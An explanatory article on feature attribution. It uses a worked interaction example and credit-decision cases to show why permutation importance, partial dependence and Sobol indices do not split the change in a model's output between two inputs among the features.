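# Why permutation importance, partial dependence and Sobol indices do not divide the change between two inputs among the features

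## What does it mean to divide the change between two inputs among the features?

A predictive model takes a list of features, such as an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and returns a number. Many models are too complicated to understand from their formulas, so researchers have built tools that describe how the output depends on each feature. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values across the data raises the model's average error. Partial dependence traces the average output as one feature takes a series of values. Sobol indices give shares of the output's variance. All three describe the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs.

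People also ask a narrower question, which is how much each feature contributed to the difference between a model's outputs for two particular inputs. Importance rankings and partial dependence plots do not show this, even though they are already available and cover the same features. To see why, we first need to define the question precisely.

### A declined loan

When a US bank turns down a credit application, it must give the applicant specific reasons or disclose the right to obtain them. For decisions based on a model of default risk, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the declined applicant's record with one that the model would accept. They ask how much each feature contributes to the difference between the two estimated risks.

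Both records are complete inputs to the model, with a value for every feature. The comparison is between two applicants, not between two features such as debt and payment history.

Someone has to choose the second record, and the choice affects how the change is divided. Nair and colleagues list several candidates, including a record with very favourable values, a record with median values, the closest record that the model would accept, and the closest one that the applicant could reach by changing only certain features. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on these notices, describe comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants.

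*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows that the feature with the largest contribution can depend on the comparison group. One applicant in the paper's simulated credit data has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When this applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency contributes most to the score gap. When the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and use 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributes most. The applicant and the model are the same in both comparisons, so explaining why the score is so bad requires specifying the comparison group.

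The two inputs can also describe the same thing at two dates. Borgonovo (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis with Finite Changes*, considers a firm that computes its best order quantity from costs, demand and other conditions, then computes it again after those conditions have changed. The manager wants to know which of those changes account for the change in the order quantity.

### What the numbers have to satisfy

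Let f be the model and n the number of features. The baseline input a and the target input b are the two complete inputs, and the change is f(b) − f(a). An additive decomposition of the change is a list of n numbers, one per feature, with

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = f(b) − f(a).

A user who asks for such a list expects the numbers to have signs, because one feature may have raised the output while another lowered it. The numbers should be in the units of the output, such as dollars if the model predicts a price or log-odds if it predicts the log-odds of default. They should sum exactly to the change. A feature with the same value in both inputs should get zero, since it cannot account for any of the change.

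*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods that aim to produce such lists, calls the last two conditions completeness and missingness. Completeness is the exact sum, which the survey describes as "the closest the field has to a universal target". Missingness is the zero for an unchanged feature.

When only one feature differs between the two inputs, completeness and missingness together require that feature to get the whole change. The survey gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, with the target (1, 1) and output 1. If the baseline is (1, 0), with output 0, only the second feature differs, so the list must be 0 and 1. If the baseline is (0, 0), the output is also 0 and the change is again 1, but both features differ, so the two conditions no longer determine the list, and disputes start with cases like this.

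### Additive models have an obvious answer

Suppose the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

If the model is a sum of functions gₖ, one for each feature, then the change in its value from a to b is already a sum of n terms, and feature k contributes gₖ(bₖ) − gₖ(aₖ). In a linear model, this contribution is the coefficient times the difference in the feature's value, the formula that both Nair and colleagues and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) start from.

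In an additive model, switching feature k from its baseline value to its target value changes the output by the same amount whatever values the other features have. That amount is the feature's obvious share, and the order of switching doesn't matter. This is also why methods that differ on other models agree in this case. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two methods in its title give identical numbers for every additive model with differentiable parts.

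If f = 2x₁ + x₂, with baseline (1, 1) and target (2, −1), the first feature rises by 1 and contributes +2, while the second falls by 2 and contributes −2. The output is 3 at both inputs, so the total change is zero even though both features moved the output. A table of unsigned importances could not show that the two contributions cancel.

### One interaction term takes the answer away

Now add a product term:

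f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂, with a = (1, 1) and b = (2, −1).

In the population of inputs, x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Every tool that averages over data needs a population, but the change between the two inputs does not depend on the population.

Two features with two values each make four corners.

| | x₂ = 1 (baseline value) | x₂ = −1 (target value) |
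|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 (baseline value) | f(a) = 6 | −2 |
| x₁ = 2 (target value) | 11 | f(b) = −3 |

The change is −3 − 6 = −9. How much of it belongs to the first feature?

Switching x₁ first, while x₂ is still 1, raises the output from 6 to 11, a change of +5. Switching x₂ afterwards lowers it from 11 to −3, a change of −14. The list for this order is +5 for x₁ and −14 for x₂. Switching x₂ first lowers the output from 6 to −2, a change of −8, and switching x₁ afterwards lowers it from −2 to −3, a change of −1. The list for this order is −1 for x₁ and −8 for x₂. Both lists sum to −9 and use only the model's outputs, but x₁ raises the output in the first list and lowers it in the second.

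The four expectations do not help to choose between them. Both features differ between a and b, so missingness constrains neither number, and any pair of numbers that sums to −9 satisfies completeness. Nair and colleagues make the same point algebraically, noting that the change in a product term involves both features at once and that someone has to allocate it. They then average over the two orders, which gives the baseline Shapley value, one of several possible rules.

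The trouble comes from an interaction, which is a part of the function that depends on several features jointly and can't be written as a sum of single-feature parts. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* points out that interaction differs from correlation. Correlation is about how features vary together in the data, while interaction is about how the model uses them. The features in the running example are independent but interact strongly. In a linear model, features can be heavily correlated without interacting.

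Whether two features interact can also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose two features each add 1 to an applicant's log-odds of default, taking them from −2 to 0. On that scale the model is additive. In probabilities, the first feature to switch raises the risk from about 12 percent to 27 percent, and the second raises it to 50 percent. Whichever feature switches second gets the larger share, so the division now depends on the order, which it did not in log-odds. Nair and colleagues prefer to work with log-odds, since lenders typically fit their models on that scale and the function is likely to be simpler there. However, the applicant's reasons then come in units that few applicants would recognise.

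### Keeping the interaction as a term of its own

One alternative to dividing the whole change among the n features is to give interactions their own terms. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2009) gives a general formula for writing a function of n features as a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset of the features. The term for the empty subset is a constant, the terms for single features are main effects, and the terms for two or more features are interactions.

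The terms depend on how one removes a feature from the function. The two usual ways, fixing the feature at a chosen value and averaging over it, lead to different decompositions. *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations* (Rabitz and Aliş, 1999) presents both as members of one family.

#### Switching features from the baseline

The anchored decomposition fixes features at the baseline. Its main effects come from switching one feature at a time from a to b while the others stay at a. Its pair terms come from switching two features together and subtracting what each did alone:

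Δᵢ = f(bᵢ, the rest at a) − f(a)

Δᵢⱼ = f(bᵢ, bⱼ, the rest at a) − Δᵢ − Δⱼ − f(a)

Terms for three or more features follow the same pattern, subtracting the terms for every smaller group of those features. Borgonovo proves that all the terms sum to exactly f(b) − f(a). The proof needs no derivatives, so the result also holds for models whose output jumps.

In the running example all the terms come from the four corners:

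- Δ₁ = f(2, 1) − f(1, 1) = 11 − 6 = +5
- Δ₂ = f(1, −1) − f(1, 1) = −2 − 6 = −8
- Δ₁₂ = f(2, −1) − Δ₁ − Δ₂ − f(1, 1) = −3 − 5 + 8 − 6 = −6

They sum to −9. The −6 means that making both switches together leaves the output 6 lower than it would be if their separate effects added up.

This decomposition accounts for the full change but does not answer the user's question. The main effects alone sum to −3, a third of the change. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) defines a feature's total effect as its main effect plus every interaction it takes part in. The total effects here are 5 − 6 = −1 and −8 − 6 = −14, which sum to −15 because the −6 is counted twice. To get two numbers with the right sum, someone has to decide how much of the −6 goes to each feature, and the decomposition contains no rule for that.

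The terms also depend on which input is the anchor. Fixing features at their values in b instead splits the same change of −9 into −1 for the first feature, −14 for the second and +6 for the interaction. The first feature's main effect and the interaction both change sign.

#### Averaging over the data

The functional ANOVA decomposition removes a feature by averaging over its distribution. (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, the statistical technique that it generalises.) Borgonovo traces it to work by Wassily Hoeffding in the 1940s, with later derivations by Efron and Stein and by Ilya Sobol', and many authors call it the Hoeffding decomposition. For independent features the terms are

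f₀ = the average output over all inputs

fᵢ(xᵢ) = the average output when feature i has the value xᵢ, minus f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = the average output when features i and j have the values xᵢ and xⱼ, minus fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ) and f₀

and so on. At every input x, the terms sum to f(x). Under independence they are also uncorrelated with one another, and so the output's variance splits into a share for each term, the fact behind Sobol indices.

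In the running example, both features have mean 0 and are independent, so the average output f₀ is 0. Averaging over x₂ with x₁ fixed removes the terms x₂ and 3x₁x₂ and leaves 2x₁. Averaging over x₁ with x₂ fixed leaves only x₂. Subtracting these terms from the output leaves the interaction, 3x₁x₂.

These are functions, where the anchored terms were numbers. To get an account of the change, write out the decomposition at b, write it out at a, and subtract. The constant cancels and each other term contributes its own difference:

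- f₁ goes from 2 to 4, a change of +2
- f₂ goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2
- f₁₂ goes from 3 to −6, a change of −9

Borgonovo proves that the change in the output equals the sum of the changes in the functional ANOVA terms whenever the features are independent.

| | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Both jointly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored at a | +5 | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| Functional ANOVA | +2 | −2 | −9 | −9 |

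Both rows are exact and describe the same change in the same model. In the second row, the two main effects cancel, so the interaction accounts for the entire change.

#### Why the two rows differ

The rows differ because the first measures change from the single input a and the second from the whole population. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti show that each functional ANOVA term is the corresponding anchored term averaged over all the baselines in the population. In the running example, moving the first feature to x₁ from a baseline (u, v) has the anchored main effect (2 + 3v)(x₁ − u). Averaging this over u and v, which both have mean 0, gives 2x₁, the function above.

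The second row would therefore change if the population changed. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that functional ANOVA coincides with the anchored decomposition at the population mean when the features are independent and the model is linear in each feature with the others held fixed. The running example meets both conditions. If the population shifted so that both features averaged 1 instead of 0, the functional ANOVA row would become +5, −8 and −6, the same as the row above it. An applicant comparing two fixed records may reasonably wonder why the explanation depends on who else applied.

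When features are correlated, "averaging over the other features" can mean averaging over their overall distribution or only over the values that occur alongside the fixed feature's value. Fumagalli and colleagues call the resulting decompositions marginal and conditional. The two agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, the conditional decomposition can produce an interaction term for a model that has no interaction. For example, if the two features in the earlier additive model 2x₁ + x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the conditional terms change by +2.5 for the first feature, −4 for the second and +1.5 for the pair. These changes sum to the correct total of zero, but the +1.5 comes from the correlation. The running example uses independent features to avoid this effect.

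This cannot happen in the decompositions that Kuo and colleagues study, which include the anchored one and functional ANOVA with independent features. They prove that if a function can be written without any term that depends on all the features in some subset, then the terms for that subset and for every subset containing it are zero in all of these decompositions. The function therefore determines whether an interaction exists, but the interaction's size and what remains for the main effects also depend on the decomposition one picks.

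#### Too many terms

With n features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms once the constant has cancelled. That is only three terms for two features, but 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. Some may be zero, but this isn't guaranteed.

Rabitz and Aliş argue that in most well-defined physical systems only the low-order terms have much effect, and in their tests on several systems the first few orders often represented the model accurately. If that holds, the list of terms is much shorter. With twenty features, there are 210 main effects and pair terms in total. These may describe the model well, but they are still not twenty numbers, one for each feature, and a good fit on average doesn't guarantee an accurate account of the change between one particular pair of inputs.

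### Local and global

A local explanation concerns one input or one pair of inputs, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour averaged over a distribution. Dividing f(b) − f(a) among the features is a local problem because it concerns only the pair a and b.

An explanation can be local in this sense even when the two inputs are far apart. If the accepted applicant is very different from the declined one, methods that describe the model in a small neighbourhood fail. Nair and colleagues make this point about LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around a single input, and Borgonovo makes it about derivatives. In the running example, the first feature moves by +1 and the second by −2, and the actual change in the output is −9. Multiplying these movements by the slopes at a, which are 5 and 4, gives a predicted change of 5 − 8 = −3. The slopes at b are −1 and 7, which give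 a prediction of −15.

Fumagalli and colleagues divide global explanations into those that explain how much the model's output varies, such as Sobol indices, and those that explain how well the model predicts, such as permutation importance. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti add a middle level between local and global, which they call "glocal", where a single target input is compared with an average over many baselines. SHAP values belong to this level because they compare one prediction with the average prediction over a data set.

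For a given model and population, permutation importance and a Sobol index of a given kind each assign one number to each feature. Neither calculation depends on the choice of a and b. The same numbers would therefore have to sum to −9 for the change from a to b, +9 for the change from b to a, and zero for the change from a to itself, which is impossible.

That argument does not rule out the curves. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (a related curve that adds up a feature's small effects, each averaged over inputs with nearby values of that feature) are also averages, but subtracting a curve's value at the baseline from its value at the target gives each feature a signed number in the right units. Whether those numbers sum to the change has to be worked out for each kind of curve. Individual conditional expectation curves involve no averaging. Each one follows a single input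 as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the input a, the curve for x₁ passes through the outputs 6 and 11, and the curve for x₂ passes through 6 and −2, but neither curve passes through b.

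## What does permutation importance measure?

To find the permutation importance of debt, a lender could shuffle the debt column in its records of past applicants, so that each applicant keeps their own income and payment history but gets someone else's debt. If the model still predicts defaults almost as well, it gets little of its accuracy from debt.

### From random forests to any model

The procedure needs a fitted model and some data with known outcomes:

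1. Fit the model, holding back part of the data.
2. Compute the model's average error on the held-back data.
3. Shuffle one feature's column, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place.
4. Compute the average error again, without refitting, and subtract the error from step 2.
5. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.
6. Restore the column and go on to the next feature.

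*Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, recommends using held-back data, because the method depends on how well the model predicts new cases, and repeating the shuffle, because any one shuffle is random. The chapter applies the procedure to a model of German credit data, shuffling each feature 100 times. Shuffling applicants' checking account status multiplies the model's error rate by about 1.18, more than shuffling any other feature.

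Breiman introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data that leaves some examples out. Breiman shuffles one variable's values among the examples left out of each tree, runs those examples down the tree, combines the trees' predictions by vote, and reports the percentage increase in misclassifications. In one data set, the forest predicts whether each of 435 members of Congress is a Republican or a Democrat from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote triples the error. A forest that uses only this vote misclassifies 4.3 percent of members, about the same as a forest that uses all 16.

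In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 8 has the second-highest importance after variable 2, yet adding it to a forest that already uses variable 2 lowers the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 percent, because the two variables carry some of the same information. A forest grown with both variables uses both, so shuffling either one raises its error, but a forest grown without variable 8 would be nearly as accurate.

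Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the method to any prediction model by shuffling the inputs to the whole model instead of the inputs to each tree. They also replace the single random shuffle with an average over all pairs of observations, giving each observation the feature value of every other one in turn. For a whole population, the importance of feature j is

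PIⱼ = E[L(f(Xⱼ′, X₋ⱼ), Y)] − E[L(f(X), Y)].

Here Y is the outcome, L is the loss (the measure of error), X₋ⱼ is all features except j, and E is the average over the population. Xⱼ′ is a new value of feature j, drawn from that feature's overall distribution independently of the other features and the outcome.

Fisher and colleagues' main definition, model reliance, divides the first average by the second instead of subtracting. They stress that either version describes only one model, and that another model may predict equally well but rely on different features. They therefore propose reporting the range of values across all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model.

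### Where 26 and 20 come from

In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ and the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the outcome is Y = f(X) plus random noise with mean 0, and the loss is squared error. Before any shuffling, the model's average loss is the variance of the noise.

Replacing x₁ by a new draw x₁′ changes the output by

f(x₁′, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂) = (2 + 3x₂)(x₁′ − x₁).

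The noise is independent of this change, so the average error rises by the average square of the change. The square of the first factor averages 4 + 9 = 13. The second factor is the difference between two independent draws with variance 1, so its square averages 2. The importance of x₁ is therefore 13 × 2 = 26. For x₂, the change in the output is (1 + 3x₁)(x₂′ − x₂), so the importance is (1 + 9) × 2 = 20.

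The noise cancels in these differences but not in the ratio version. If the noise has variance 1, the ratios are 27 and 21, and if it has variance 10, they are 3.6 and 3. The ratio also becomes numerically unstable when the model's original error is close to zero (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018, *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*).

### Why these numbers do not divide the change

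The change to divide among the features is f(b) − f(a) = −9, where a = (1, 1) and b = (2, −1). The formula for PIⱼ doesn't include a or b, so the importances are 26 and 20 whichever two inputs we compare.

Permutation importance also has the wrong units for dividing f(b) − f(a). If the model predicts a price in dollars, f(b) − f(a) is in dollars, but a rise in squared error is in squared dollars. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the change by 100 and the importances by 10,000. If the loss is misclassification, as in Breiman's forests, the importances are in errors per hundred cases.

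Permutation importances also have no direction. Casalicchio and colleagues define importance as a feature's value for predictive performance, regardless of the shape or direction of its effect. If we reverse the sign of both the model and the outcome in the example, the change from a to b becomes +9, but the importances are still 26 and 20. An importance can be negative, but this means that the model predicts better with the feature scrambled. It doesn't show whether the feature pushed a given output up or down. Fisher and colleagues give the case of a model that treats a feature as positively correlated with the outcome when the correlation is negative.

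And what would the importances sum to? Split each into the part due to the feature alone and the part due to the product term:

| | Feature alone | Interaction | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| x₂ | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The interaction enters both rows in full, because shuffling either feature spoils the product. The two importances sum to 46, but shuffling both features at once raises the error by only 8 + 2 + 18 = 28. With three features in an interaction, it would count three times. The output's variance is not the missing total either. It is 14 here, and Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that permutation importances do not in general sum to it. (Half of each importance, 13 and 10, is the feature's total Sobol index multiplied by the output's variance.)

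Removing the interaction fixes only the double counting. For the additive model 2x₁ + x₂, the importances are 8 and 2, but the features contribute +2 and −2 to the change from a to b.

### The version for a single input

Permutation importance averages over the population, which is one obstacle to using it to divide the change between two inputs among the features, but the same operation can be applied to one input at a time. Casalicchio and colleagues define a feature's importance for a single observation as the average change in that observation's error when the feature takes the values found in the rest of the data. They show that averaging these importances over all observations gives the global importance.

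At a = (1, 1), redrawing x₁ changes the output by 5(x₁′ − 1), whose square averages 25 × 2 = 50. Redrawing x₂ changes the output by 4(x₂′ − 1), whose square averages 32. The same calculation at b gives 5 for x₁ and 98 for x₂. The first feature therefore matters more at a and the second matters far more at b, but the population figures of 26 and 20 don't show this reversal.

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) show in *LUCID* that, under squared loss, the score for one input is the sum of two terms, which they call dispersion and displacement. Dispersion is the variance of the outputs across the redraws. Displacement is the squared distance between the actual output and the average of the redrawn outputs.

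| | Dispersion | Displacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at a | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| x₂ at a | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| x₁ at b | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| x₂ at b | 49 | 49 | 98 |

Neither term can be negative, so these scores cannot sum to −9. They sum to 82 at a and 103 at b. Subtracting the scores at a from those at b gives −45 for x₁ and +66 for x₂, which sum to +21, not −9. These differences also have the wrong signs to be contributions in any ordinary sense. The −45 means only that the output is less sensitive to redrawing x₁ at b than at a.

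A variant without the square, *local permutation importance*, comes closer to dividing the change between two inputs. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) defines it as the average change in the prediction itself when one feature takes values from across the data. It has a sign and the units of the output. At input a, it gives −5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂, which sum to −9.

This is a coincidence, because the calculation at a never uses b. If b were (2, 1), the numbers would still be −5 and −4, but the change would be +5, all of it due to x₁. To use both inputs, one can compute how far the output at b lies above its average when the feature is redrawn, then subtract the same quantity at a. This gives −7 for x₁ and −11 for x₂, a total of −18. Each number is the change in the feature's functional ANOVA main effect (+2 for x₁, −2 for x₂) plus the entire change in the interaction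 (−9), so the total counts the interaction change twice.

### Correlated features and inputs that do not exist

So far the features have been independent. When they are not, shuffling one column creates combinations that never occur in the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy (*Please Stop Permuting Features*, a preprint later published as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*). Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data do not constrain those predictions, yet they count fully towards the importance.

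Hooker and Mentch show how this goes wrong in a small experiment. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They train random forests on 200 points, which lie along the diagonal of a square. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions depend little on x₂. In the two empty corners, each tree can only predict an average of training points from somewhere along the diagonal, and which points it averages may depend on x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many points towards those corners, so the predictions change and x₂ looks important. Neural networks fail differently. A hundred networks trained on such data disagree much more in the corners than near the diagonal, and these fluctuations are also counted as importance.

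Hooker and Mentch's main test case has ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that is a linear function of them plus a little noise. The coefficients of x₁ to x₅ are all 1, and those of x₆ to x₁₀ are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x₁ and x₂ can be correlated. In each of 50 simulations with 2,000 observations, they train a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, then rank the features by permutation importance.

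With no correlation, permutation importance ranks the features correctly for all three models, including the tie among the first five. With a correlation of 0.9, it still does so for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks it ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The problem therefore requires both correlation and a model flexible enough to give odd predictions where it has no data. In a variant with smaller coefficients for x₁ and x₂, larger samples removed the inflation in their importance when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

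### Restricting the shuffle

The usual fix is conditional permutation, which draws a feature's new value only from values that are plausible given the other features. Pregnancy status would then vary among women and stay fixed for men.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) test two ways of doing this on the same ten-feature case. One converts every feature to a normal scale, predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts back. The other uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their dependence on one another. They also compute reference values from the true function. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the reference value for x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332, while the value for x₃ to x₅ stays near 0.17.

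With free shuffling at a correlation of 0.9, the importances of x₁ and x₂ stay close to their uncorrelated values for the linear model and the neural network, but rise for the random forest. With either restriction, the linear model and the neural network come close to the reference values, but the forest's results vary more.

Only part of that gap is extrapolation error, because the reference values are for conditional redraws, not free shuffling. For free shuffling, a formula that Hooker and Mentch prove for linear models gives x₁ an importance of 0.1667 whatever the correlation. The linear model and the neural network were therefore about right for free shuffling, and extrapolation is needed to explain only the forest's extra importance.

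The problem is clearer in Borgonovo and colleagues' analysis of the Boston Housing data, which has 13 features and 506 records. They fit a linear regression with pairwise interactions, which explains about 92 percent of the variance in the test data. Free shuffling gives an importance of about 220 to the share of land zoned for large lots and about 95 to the crime rate, both more than the variance of the house values, which is about 84. Shuffling the prediction errors instead reduces these importances to 0.72 and 0.65. With knockoffs, the zoning variable still has an importance of 54, so the two corrections can give very different results. The importances are much less inflated for a random forest trained on the same data.

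SHAP values sum exactly to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but they also depend on extrapolation to unrealistic combinations of features when the calculation ignores the correlation between features. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the same regression gives the property tax rate a SHAP value of 448.

### Conditional importance measures something else

Conditional permutation removes unrealistic inputs, but it also changes what is measured. Free shuffling measures how much the fitted model uses a feature, while conditional permutation measures how much the model uses the information in that feature that the other features lack. *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, 2025) treats the two as estimates of different theoretical quantities. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package, places them at the ends of a range,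 depending on which other features the analyst conditions on when redrawing the feature. Conditioning on none gives ordinary permutation importance, and conditioning on all of them gives the conditional version.

The difference is large when features overlap. If two columns are identical, a conditional redraw always returns the original value, so both get an importance of zero even if the model depends on them for all its accuracy. Wang and colleagues deal with this by also redrawing groups of features together, such as temperature and season in bicycle rental data.

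Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation, or retraining the model without the feature, instead of free shuffling. Zhu and Apley object that understating a feature's importance is just as worrying as extrapolating. For example, in the ten-feature case with a correlation of 0.9, the reference value for conditional importance is 0.0332 for x₁ and 0.0438 for x₇, although the coefficient of x₁ is twice as large. That order is sensible for deciding which measurement to stop collecting, since x₂ can stand in for x₁, but misleading for understanding what the model does with its inputs. Zhu and Apley propose an importance measure built from accumulated local effects to avoid both problems.

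Whichever side is right, the change from a to b remains undivided. Keep f, a and b from the running example and let the two features have a correlation of 0.9:

| Correlation | Free shuffling: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ | f(b) − f(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26, 20 | 26, 20 | −9 |
| 0.9 | 40.6, 34.6 | 4.9, 3.8 | −9 |

These figures use the exact function, so they contain no extrapolation error. When the features are correlated, free shuffling gives larger numbers because of the product term, and conditional redraws give smaller ones because x₁ varies little once x₂ is fixed.

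## What do Sobol indices divide up?

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the model's output over a population of inputs. Each feature and each group of features has an index, which is its share of that variance. Unlike permutation importances, which have no total to sum to, the shares sum to exactly 1, so they are easy to misread as shares of the change from a to b. In the running example, the variance is 14, while the change from a to b is −9.

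Engineers and scientists use Sobol indices to study large computer models, such as those of semiconductors, aircraft wings, the climate and malaria control (Owen, 2016, *Sobol’ Indices*). These models are usually slow to run and have no readable formula, so it helps to know which inputs matter. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) lists three uses: ranking the features, finding features that can safely be held constant, and simplifying the model by dropping its high-order interactions.

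### From the functional ANOVA terms to the variance

The functional ANOVA decomposition writes the output as f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂. In the running example f₀ = 0, f₁ = 2x₁, f₂ = x₂ and f₁₂ = 3x₁x₂. The variance is the average of (f − f₀)², and squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross terms:

(f − f₀)² = f₁² + f₂² + f₁₂² + 2f₁f₂ + 2f₁f₁₂ + 2f₂f₁₂.

When the inputs are independent, every cross term averages to zero. For f₁f₂ this follows directly, because f₁ and f₂ are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, which are both zero.

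The product f₁f₁₂ needs another step because both factors depend on x₁. If we hold x₁ fixed and average over the population distribution of x₂, f₁ is constant and f₁₂ averages to zero, because its definition subtracts everything that x₁ explains alone. The variance calculation, however, averages over the values of x₂ that occur with that particular x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the two distributions are the same, so f₁f₁₂ averages to zero. The same argument applies to f₂f₁₂.

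In the example, the cross terms are multiples of x₁x₂, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂², which all average to zero. The squares average 4, 1 and 9, so

variance of f = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14.

The same reasoning applies to any number n of features. Any two terms differ in at least one feature, and averaging their product over that feature gives zero. The output's variance is therefore the sum of the variances of all 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

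### First-order, higher-order and total indices

Let D be the output's variance and Dᵤ the variance of the term for a group of features u. The Sobol index of the group is

Sᵤ = Dᵤ / D.

This share is called the first-order index for a single feature and a higher-order index for a group of two or more. A feature's total index is the sum of its first-order index and the indices of all larger groups that contain it. Equivalently, it is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when one knows the values of all the other features.

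| | Variance | Index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone (first-order) | 4 | 0.286 |
| x₂ alone (first-order) | 1 | 0.071 |
| x₁ and x₂ jointly (second-order) | 9 | 0.643 |
| x₁ total | 13 | 0.929 |
| x₂ total | 10 | 0.714 |

The first three rows sum to 14 and to 1. The two totals sum to 23 and to 1.643, because both include the interaction. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that total indices always sum to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if the model is additive.

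The first-order indices sum to only 0.357 here, and Sobol′ warns against ranking features by first-order indices when their sum is well below 1. He imagines a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each amount may have a small index of its own while the pair has a large one, which suggests that compounds containing both elements are important.

A small total index is better evidence that a feature can be ignored. If it is zero, a continuous model does not depend on the feature, so the feature cannot have contributed to any change. If it is small but positive, one can hold the feature constant and lose little accuracy. Sobol′ proves that when the constant is a random value of the feature, there is at least an even chance that the average squared error, as a share of D, is less than three times the total index.

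### Estimating the indices by sampling

Nobody needs to work out the functional ANOVA terms to compute the indices. Sobol′ describes the sampling algorithm as the main breakthrough of his original 1990 paper, since the definition itself was fairly obvious. For feature i it works as follows:

1. Draw two inputs, x and z, independently from the population.
2. Run the model at x.
3. Run it at a hybrid input that keeps feature i from x and takes everything else from z. Multiply the two outputs.
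4. Run it at the opposite hybrid, which takes feature i from z and keeps everything else from x. Subtract this output from the output at x, square the difference and halve it.
5. Repeat for many pairs and average.

The average of the products in step 3 is f₀² + Dᵢ, because the two inputs share only feature i and the contributions of all other terms average to zero. The average of the numbers in step 4 is the total variance of feature i, which is its total index times D. Every term that does not involve the feature is the same at both inputs, so the subtraction removes it.

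Suppose one draw gives x = a and z = b. For x₁, the product is f(1, 1) × f(1, −1) = 6 × (−2) = −12, and step 4 gives ½(6 − 11)² = 12.5. For x₂, the product is 6 × 11 = 66, and step 4 gives ½(6 + 2)² = 32. A single draw is a very poor estimate, but over many draws the products average 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and the halved squares average 13 for x₁ and 10 for x₂.

The differences inside those squares are the main effects of the anchored decomposition. Starting from a, switching x₁ raises the output by 5 and switching x₂ lowers it by 8. A feature's total variance is thus half the average squared anchored main effect over all pairs of inputs. The calculation uses the signed effects for a and b, but squaring removes their signs and averaging removes what is specific to that pair.

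Estimating all first-order and total indices for n features takes n + 2 model runs per draw, so ten features and 1,000 draws need 12,000 runs. This is trivial for most trained predictive models but a heavy computational load for a slow simulation, so analysts often fit a faster approximation to the simulation and study that instead. The procedure cannot run on a fixed set of observations alone. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, trains a predictive model on the observations to stand in for the unknown mechanism and estimates first-order indices from the model.

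### What squaring and averaging remove

Owen gives the example of a flood model with eight inputs. The overflow at a dyke, in metres, is the river's level plus the height of the flood, minus the height of the dyke and the level of the bank. The total index for the overflow is 0.35 for the year's maximum flow and 0.28 for the dyke's height. Both indices are positive, although more water raises the overflow and a higher dyke lowers it. If the dyke is one metre higher in the second of two scenarios, it contributes −1 metre to the change in overflow, but neither the sign nor the size of that contribution can be recovered from the index of 0.28.

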